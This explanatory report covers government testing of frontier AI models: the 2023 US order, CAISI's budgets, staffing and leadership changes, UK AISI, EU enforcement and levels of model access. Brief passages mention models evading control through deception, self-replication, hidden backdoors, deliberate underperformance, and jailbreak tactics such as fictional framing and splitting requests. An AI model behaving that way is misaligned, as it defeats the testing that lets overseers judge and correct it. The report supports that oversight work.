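# Government testing of frontier AI models: tools, red-teaming standards and whether public agencies can keep pace

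## What the 2023 order asked for, and which public bodies test AI models now

Public agencies test frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United States and the United Kingdom both announced dedicated testing teams in the first days of November 2023. Much of the American team's early programme came from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a set of presidential instructions to federal agencies dated 30 October. A president can issue or cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump cancelled this one in January 2025, but much of the testing continued under new names.

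### Four terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when President Biden signed the order, but it no longer is, because developers have since released better models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a stated scoring method. To measure hacking ability, for instance, an evaluator can connect a model to a simulated company network, tell it to reach a particular file, and count how many of the required steps it completes.

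A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a well-known benchmark, MMLU, in 2020. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school physics to professional law. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. An evaluation may use one benchmark, several, or none. A biologist who spends a week questioning a model is also running an evaluation, if she has decided beforehand how to score the answers.

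Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully, so that its developer can fix the faults. For example, a red-teamer might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. If it refuses, she might present the request as a scene in a novel or split it into ten questions that each look harmless.

### The order's instructions on testing

Section 3(d) of the order defines red-teaming more broadly, as an organised search for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often carried out under controlled conditions and together with the developer. These flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The definition covers the nerve-agent exercise above, but also many tests that a specialist would now call capability evaluations, in which nobody is trying to get round a refusal. "Red-team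 results" elsewhere in the order can therefore mean the results of almost any safety test that a company has run.

The order gave most of the testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate industry. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a checklist of the agency's assignments, has nine items, some of which have little to do with model testing (one concerns companies that sell synthetic DNA). The table gives the tasks that bear on testing, with the order's day counts converted to calendar dates.

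| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, covering generative AI | NIST | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| Companion to NIST's secure software framework, covering generative AI and "dual-use foundation models" | NIST | 270 days |
| An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity | NIST | 270 days |
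| Guidelines that enable developers to red-team their models | NIST | 270 days |
| Testing environments, such as testbeds | NIST, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 270 days |
| A plan for model evaluation tools and AI testbeds | Energy Department | 270 days |
| A requirement that developers report on their models, red-team results included | Commerce Department | 90 days (28 January 2024) |

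The order required NIST only to launch a benchmarking initiative within 270 days and set no deadline for producing any benchmarks. The red-teaming guidelines were for developers testing their own models and excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. NIST published four draft documents under the order in April 2024.

The Energy Department got the more technical job, presumably because its laboratories already look after the country's nuclear weapons and have staff with security clearances. It had to plan testbeds, which the order defines as facilities or mechanisms equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". It also had to plan tools to find out whether a model can produce outputs that amount to a threat or hazard in six areas: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. The department had to develop guardrails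 against those risks as well. It had 270 days to develop the plan and, as far as the law and available money allowed, carry it out.

The most ambitious requirement in that paragraph of the order was that the department's tools be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could then do. So the drafters wanted tests that would still work on models released a year or two after October 2023. Such tests are much harder to build, because nobody can try them on a model that does not exist yet.

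The reporting duty was the only part of this programme that bound companies. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Secretary had to require developers of dual-use foundation models to provide ongoing reports on their training plans, who held the models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

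The order's term "dual-use foundation model" meant roughly what people now call a frontier model with dangerous abilities. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added refusals and filters.

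A developer would otherwise have had to test a model to learn whether it had to report its tests, so the order used the amount of computation in training, which a company can calculate in advance, as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Secretary set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they met a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, measured by theoretical maximum capacity. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would reach the main training threshold in about eleven and a half days.

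The timetable also had a gap, because companies' reports were due from day 90 but NIST had until day 270 to explain how to red-team. In the meantime, the order required reports to include the results of any tests the company had run on whether its model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. Much of what public agencies test for today was on that list.

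The reporting section required developers to tell the government the results of their own tests. It did not require them to hand over a model for government testing, so officials who wanted to run tests themselves had to ask. It also gave no agency the power to delay a release.

### What outlived the revocation

Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office with *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 presidential actions. Three days later, his *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that obstructed a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance".

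Cancelling Biden's order ended the instruction to collect reports from developers. It did not abolish the testing centre, because the order had never mentioned one and the Commerce Department had announced it by its own decision two days after the signing. The department's interagency group on AI and national security, the TRAINS Taskforce, dates from November 2024. It was still contributing comments to evaluations in May 2026, according to the centre, which was by then called CAISI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is older than the order, and NIST still listed it on its website on 30 September 2026. The Energy Department remains among the agencies with which the centre is supposed to develop evaluation methods.

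The only legal requirement was gone, and the remaining work of measurement and writing guidance depended on companies' consent. A June 2026 order has since singled out models whose cyber capabilities meet a classified threshold.

### The public testers

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with car safety. The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data, and then sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. In AI, governments have mostly split testing, publishing results and setting standards among different bodies, or have not set standards.

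The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department relaunched it under the CAISI name in June 2025. The announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The unit's third name followed from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Executive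 Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the order changed the government's wording but not the scope of existing law.

CAISI tests models and writes guidance. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST's description includes no enforcement powers, and part of the centre's brief is to represent the United States abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, CAISI's officials had been asked to report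 informally to a White House office.

**UK AISI.** The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models, often before release, and publishes research and guidance. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), a trade press article, describes technical guidance the institute issued in October 2026 on gaps that show up while developers train and evaluate frontier models. The institute is not a regulator, and no statute gives it a right to see a model or to stop one, so its legal position is much like CAISI's.

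The **EU AI Office** is the only one of these bodies that enforces law. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can fine developers that break the rules. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. The Office also steered the drafting of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

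The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Singapore. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint testing exercises and compare methods, but the network has no legal powers.

American states are starting to test AI models too. In November 2026 New York's governor launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes as the first state-run testing programme in the country, with more than 80 scientists and a centre at Binghamton University. The centre can study only what companies make public, so it cannot test unreleased models. New York also has an enforceable law, the RAISE Act, which from January 2027 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks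 and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

### Two senses of keeping pace

For a public tester, keeping pace can mean testing each important model in time for the results to help. They help most while the developer can still change the model, or while officials can still warn the people whose systems it could attack. The 2023 order gave NIST 270 days for its guidelines, and in that time Anthropic released Claude 3, OpenAI released GPT-4o and Meta released Llama 3.1. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a respectable number for a small office, but it doesn't show how many important models came out untested, or how many results arrived too late to change anything. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case, because officials can still warn users about what they find but nobody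 can recall the copies. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

The other sense is having tests hard enough to tell models apart. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and by the middle of 2024 several companies were reporting between 88% and 89% for their best models. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The instruction to the Energy Department to allow for "near-term extrapolations" was an attempt to anticipate this problem.

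An agency can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. It might test every new model in the week before release, but with a saturated test that can't show which models are more dangerous. Or it might have an excellent test but receive the model a month after everyone else.

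## Hiring and paying for a public testing team

Governments need skilled people to test models in time and to keep the tests hard enough, and they have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies whose models they test. In 2026 the American centre, CAISI, had $10 million a year from Congress and lost two directors between April and July. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, had several times as much money and several times as many staff.

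### The skills a testing body needs

Machine-learning engineers get the model running and write the agent scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak, so test results depend partly on the engineers' skill.

Cybersecurity specialists build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without touching real systems. They also judge how much skill a successful break-in took. Biologists and chemists write questions that a model can't answer from a textbook, and they can tell when a fluent answer would fail in a laboratory. Statisticians work out how many times to repeat a test to distinguish a real difference between two models from chance.

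Some testers need security clearances. Checking whether a model's answer contains dangerous information about nuclear weapons may require comparing it with classified facts, and the cyber threshold in the June 2026 order is also classified. An American clearance can take many months and normally requires citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign nationals who work in machine learning. CAISI can use uncleared staff for its unclassified evaluations, but someone has to connect those evaluations with the classified work.

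Engineers who know frontier models well are probably the hardest to hire, and those who also hold a security clearance must be rarer still. Biologists and statisticians have long worked in government laboratories, where the gap with private pay is smaller. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

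### Public pay and private pay

In 2025 the ordinary US federal pay scales stopped at $195,200 a year, with a few exceptions for senior posts. UK AISI's job adverts that year offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, more than half the pay was a special allowance on top of a normal civil-service salary. At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, so the two governments had almost the same pay ceiling.

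OpenAI and Anthropic were then advertising base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, plus shares. An engineer at the bottom of that range would have lost at least a third of her salary by moving to a federal job. The shares can also be an obstacle, because US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. An engineer who still owns shares in a developer may have to sell them or avoid working on that company's models.

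Kratsios's answer to the pay gap was to recruit people for "tours of duty", limited spells in government before they return to industry or research. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 already lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies. A House bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would create a pilot programme that includes private companies, but it would serve the federal cyber-defence agency, CISA, rather than CAISI.

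Engineers who join for short stays bring current knowledge, but they have to learn the team's tools and earlier results, and may leave soon after becoming useful. The team also has to keep its tests running after the people who wrote them have left.

The centre's first senior appointees came mostly from outside AI companies. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists five people, two from universities, two from government and one from a non-profit. The non-profit appointee, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center and earlier led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. He became head of AI safety, responsible for evaluating models for national security risks.

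### Budgets and headcounts

Press accounts of the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI differ mainly in what they count as CAISI's funding. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts it at about $15 million for the year and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The higher CAISI figure includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

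The two accounts imply similar British budgets of $80 million (eight times $10 million) and a little under $90 million (a little under six times $15 million). UK AISI put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025, or about $88 million at the same exchange rate.

The $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on. FedScoop reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years, so inflation has reduced what the money buys while models have become more numerous and capable. A two-year loan can pay for equipment or a contract, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

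Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff but gives neither number. UK AISI advertised a technical team of more than 100 in 2025. If Transformer's comparison used a similar figure, CAISI had perhaps thirty people.

With six times the money and three times the staff, UK AISI would also have about twice as much to spend per employee. Some of the money goes to grants for outside researchers and some to computing, which is expensive when a test runs an agent hundreds of times on long tasks. UK AISI has also advertised priority access to a public supercomputing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use the programme too, so that figure shouldn't be added to the institute's budget.

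CAISI also depends on its parent agency, NIST, which faces budget cuts. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts NIST's current budget at $1.85 billion and Trump's request for fiscal 2027 at $854 million. A House subcommittee proposed $1.3 billion in April. The proposed cuts to NIST's own work are smaller than these totals suggest, because the current budget includes $662 million in earmarks (money members of Congress direct to particular projects) and the House version includes $275 million. Excluding earmarks, the House proposal would cut NIST's budget by about 14% and Trump's would cut it by about 28%.

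### How many testers the work would take

A rough calculation shows what such budgets can cover. Five American developers have had testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In the second half of 2025 they released ten major models between them, leaving out small, specialised and open-weight versions:

- OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5
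- Google: Gemini 3 Pro
- xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4.1
- Microsoft: MAI-1-preview

The remaining inputs are assumptions. Suppose that six people spend four weeks on each model. Of the 26 weeks in the period, each person loses four to holidays, illness and training. Half of the remaining 22 go on building new tests, writing guidance and talking to other agencies, which leaves 11 weeks for testing models. Then:

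staff needed = (models × people per model × weeks per model) ÷ testing weeks per person

= (10 × 6 × 4) ÷ 11 = 240 ÷ 11 ≈ 22

The number of testers needed depends heavily on how thorough each test is. The table uses the same ten models and 11 testing weeks, and rounds up to whole people.

| Weeks per model | 4 people per model | 6 people per model | 10 people per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
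| 4 | 15 | 22 | 37 |
| 8 | 30 | 44 | 73 |

Ten models in six months is close to CAISI's actual rate. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, less than two years after its first agreements with developers, or about eleven every six months. Some were probably much smaller than the one assumed here, and some covered foreign models. Each additional model on the list would add 24 person-weeks of work, or slightly more than two members of staff.

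The average also understates the demand for testers in the busiest weeks. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out between 12 and 24 November 2025. Testing each one for the four weeks before its release would have required four teams to work at once for more than two weeks. That takes 24 people, with nobody on leave or building new tests. An agency with 22 testers would have had to drop a model, shorten its tests or ask a company to delay its release, which the agency had no power to require.

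If each tester costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and office space, 22 testers would cost $6.6 million, or about two-thirds of CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation. The other $3.4 million would have to pay for computing, managers, outside experts and everybody who writes standards. At $500,000 each, which is closer to what it would cost to match developers' salaries, the testers alone would cost $11 million.

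CAISI can probably afford to test the main American models reasonably well, but it can't also afford long tests, large computing bills and reserve staff for a month like November 2025.

### Changes at the top of CAISI

In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job leading CAISI. Officials acted after they realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, and some officials thought this was why he was removed, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

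The worry behind objections to such an appointment is reasonable, since a director who recently left one developer would be judging former colleagues and their competitors. Agencies usually handle this by keeping the person out of decisions about the old employer. Removing him altogether probably hurt recruitment more than that would have, because working at a frontier developer is about the best preparation for testing frontier models. Anyone with that background now has to consider that a political quarrel with a former employer could end a government job within a week.

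Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the government. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A department official said the appointment had been understood as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already reviewing candidates for the permanent post. By 8 November CAISI still had no permanent director, and ABC News also reported staff departures, without saying how many.

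Raman has had to run CAISI while also running all of NIST. Even before he took over, it was unclear who was responsible for the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage it, according to a report relayed by CNA.

Transformer reports that UK AISI also got an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The interim appointment seems to have done less harm there, perhaps because the institute had more money and closer links with the rest of government.

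### The quality of the staff

CAISI kept its technical reputation through these changes. Transformer wrote in July that its staff were widely considered some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and Christiano was still its head of AI safety. AI developers have praised its work, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

Praise from the companies is useful evidence, because their engineers see the testers' work and can tell whether it is competent. But it isn't independent, since a developer may prefer a friendly technical office to a security agency that might delay its releases.

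Published reports credit the British team with more discoveries. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which reports the tests done on it. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found faults that the companies fixed without crediting it or that officials kept secret. But with less than a third of UK AISI's staff, CAISI would probably find fewer faults even if its members were just as good.

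### The bills to fund CAISI and put it into law

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close or reshape it by administrative decision. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced in January 2026 that he would try to make it permanent. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for much the same work. Kratsios supported him but wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. By July, he was telling the House that the centre needed resources to hire people who could test models.

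Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Cybersecurity Dive adds that CAISI could have hired "critical technical experts" on salaries above the usual government limits. Without that provision, a larger budget would have let the centre hire more people but not match the offers that the best of them receive elsewhere.

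The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and made it responsible for licensing the private organisations that audit developers. The most disputed part, which did not concern CAISI, would have stopped states from making their own laws on the development of frontier models. Most Democrats objected to how far that restriction went.

The narrower *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, left that dispute out. Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would establish the centre in law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. One reason to move it is that NIST is part of the Commerce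 Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth, and that can conflict with finding fault with American products.

The bill provides $20 million a year. Obernolte told the July hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources said House rules prevented the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill's funding would be a third more than the $15 million that CAISI had in 2026 with its loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the increase to let the centre do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

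Neither bill would by itself fund CAISI. An authorisation approves spending up to a certain amount, and Congress then has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. The amounts are small for such bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in regular funding for the group of agencies that includes the Commerce Department. Even $100 million would be only about 0.12% of that.

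In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gives the terms as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which matches the June draft, not the version the science committee approved.

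Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The partnership behind the June draft may not last. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, incident reports and state laws. Trahan has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and she may go ahead without him.

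CAISI's funding has been less divisive. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Kratsios has told Congress that the centre could use more resources, but he didn't commit the White House to a figure.

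## Getting access to the models

A public testing team needs access to models as well as money and staff. It can download open-weight models like any other user, but the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini stay on their developers' servers. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the developers decide how much access to those models public testers get. In the European Union, the Commission has had a legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026.

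### What each kind of access shows

A tester can always open an account and use the public product. This shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model and requires almost nothing from the developer. But the product includes safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop people using a model for harm. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered without them. Limits on the number of questions per account may also leave her with too few answers for reliable statistics. This testing also happens only after release, when people with bad intentions can already use the product.

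Pre-deployment access lets testers find out whether a model is dangerous before its release, while the developer can still change it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside testers can learn from each kind of access and the burden it places on the developer. Sharing an early version requires staff to supervise the testers and may delay the release. Developers can also share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

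Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got round the protections, and gives a better estimate of the most it can do. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, or switch off the separate programs that screen questions and answers. The danger is that the tester, or anyone who steals her login, then has a capable assistant that will help with a cyber attack.

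Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. A tester who can read the full text has a better chance of telling whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or from an undisclosed refusal. The written reasoning is useful evidence but not proof, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

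With fine-tuning access, the tester can train the model further on her own examples. This shows whether a determined user could bring out abilities that don't appear in response to ordinary questions, which matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves. The risk to the developer is that somebody could leak the tester's training examples, which may amount to instructions for removing the safeguards.

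Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in the same class as access to log-probabilities, which a tester can convert into the probability of each possible next word. Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of attempts a test needs. Suppose a model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question about a dangerous procedure only 2% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one at least once, because 0.98<sup>149</sup> is just under 0.05. With log-probabilities, she can calculate the 2% after asking the question once. But a skilled analyst can also use them to work out details of the model's size and design, which developers keep secret.

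Access to the weights lets a tester look inside the model as it works and search for a hidden backdoor or signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. On open-weight models, researchers using such methods have found harmful behaviour that questions alone had missed. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying this on a closed model. Access to the weights is also the riskiest kind to grant, because a thief who copies them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving the tester a restricted interface, or by having the tester work on site.

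Internal documents, such as those on the training data, filters or company results, help an evaluator judge what the developer says about its own tests. Developers may disclose very little. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Full transcripts would have let METR check that, but transcripts can contain dangerous details about particular pathogens. Documents also can't replace access to the model, since a backdoor may be very hard to find by asking questions, even with the full training data.

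Charnock and colleagues group all this into three access levels, based on the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term technically. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, a version without refusals, the written reasoning, filters that the tester can switch off | The model's standing instructions, the broad topics in its training data, how its filters work, brief statements about the developer's own results | At least 20 business days |
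| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | The settings used in the product, a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | The model's internal workings, the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They think developers could offer AL2 today without serious security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have already gone some way towards it by giving CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their filters, the filters' scores and lists of known weaknesses. The levels are based on published information, though, so private arrangements may give more access.

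### The American agreements

The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the centre to receive major new models before and after their public release. The centre and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The centre would suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

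On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before and after release, as well as other research. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

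The 2026 announcement describes the testing in more detail than the 2024 one. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so its testers can measure abilities that safeguards would mask in the public product. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, because a question about a subject such as nuclear weapons can itself contain secrets that officials can't type into a company's website.

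CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many took place before release, which companies' models they covered or what access each involved. An evaluation could involve a month of testing a helpful-only model or a few days of testing a public one, so the total is weak evidence of how good the access was.

The announcements also leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the agreements:

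- how many days CAISI gets with each model, and how long before release
- whether a company must offer every major model or may choose
- whether testers can read the full written reasoning, or fine-tune the model
- who decides what CAISI may publish
- what happens when either side wants to stop

The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework in August 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

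Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of removable safeguards would help attackers. Publishing the number of days seems less likely to help them.

### Consent in Britain and legal power in Europe

Britain also relies on companies' consent for access to their models. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* traces the arrangement to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, where companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary safety testing. NIST credits joint research by UK AISI and CAISI with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

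Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it is complying with the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could spread across the EU. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that obstructs the evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

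The Commission has started by asking companies for documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in late August. One asked developers about safety, security and the independent evaluations they had arranged. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission could follow up with an evaluation under Article 92, but there was no public sign of one by early December.

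It is also unclear whether the EU could have carried out many evaluations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The Commission can also call on outside experts and is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In September, the Commission told reporters that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but wouldn't discuss particular models.

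*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. No American or British testing body can do that. But the EU AI Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the European market, so it doesn't clearly give the Commission a right to test every model before release. CAISI and UK AISI often test models before release by agreement with developers.

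### Testing without revealing the questions or the model

Access also carries a risk for testers. If they send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and the questions may end up in the training data for its next model. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, but it will rarely do so. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe this as a choice about which side takes the risk. They expect a way around it to be especially useful to government bodies.

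CAISI is working on the problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data its users can't see. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March, under which the partners will use OpenMined's program PySyft and do research to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives no procedure or results, and its examples concern AI's effect on workers' productivity rather than dangerous abilities.

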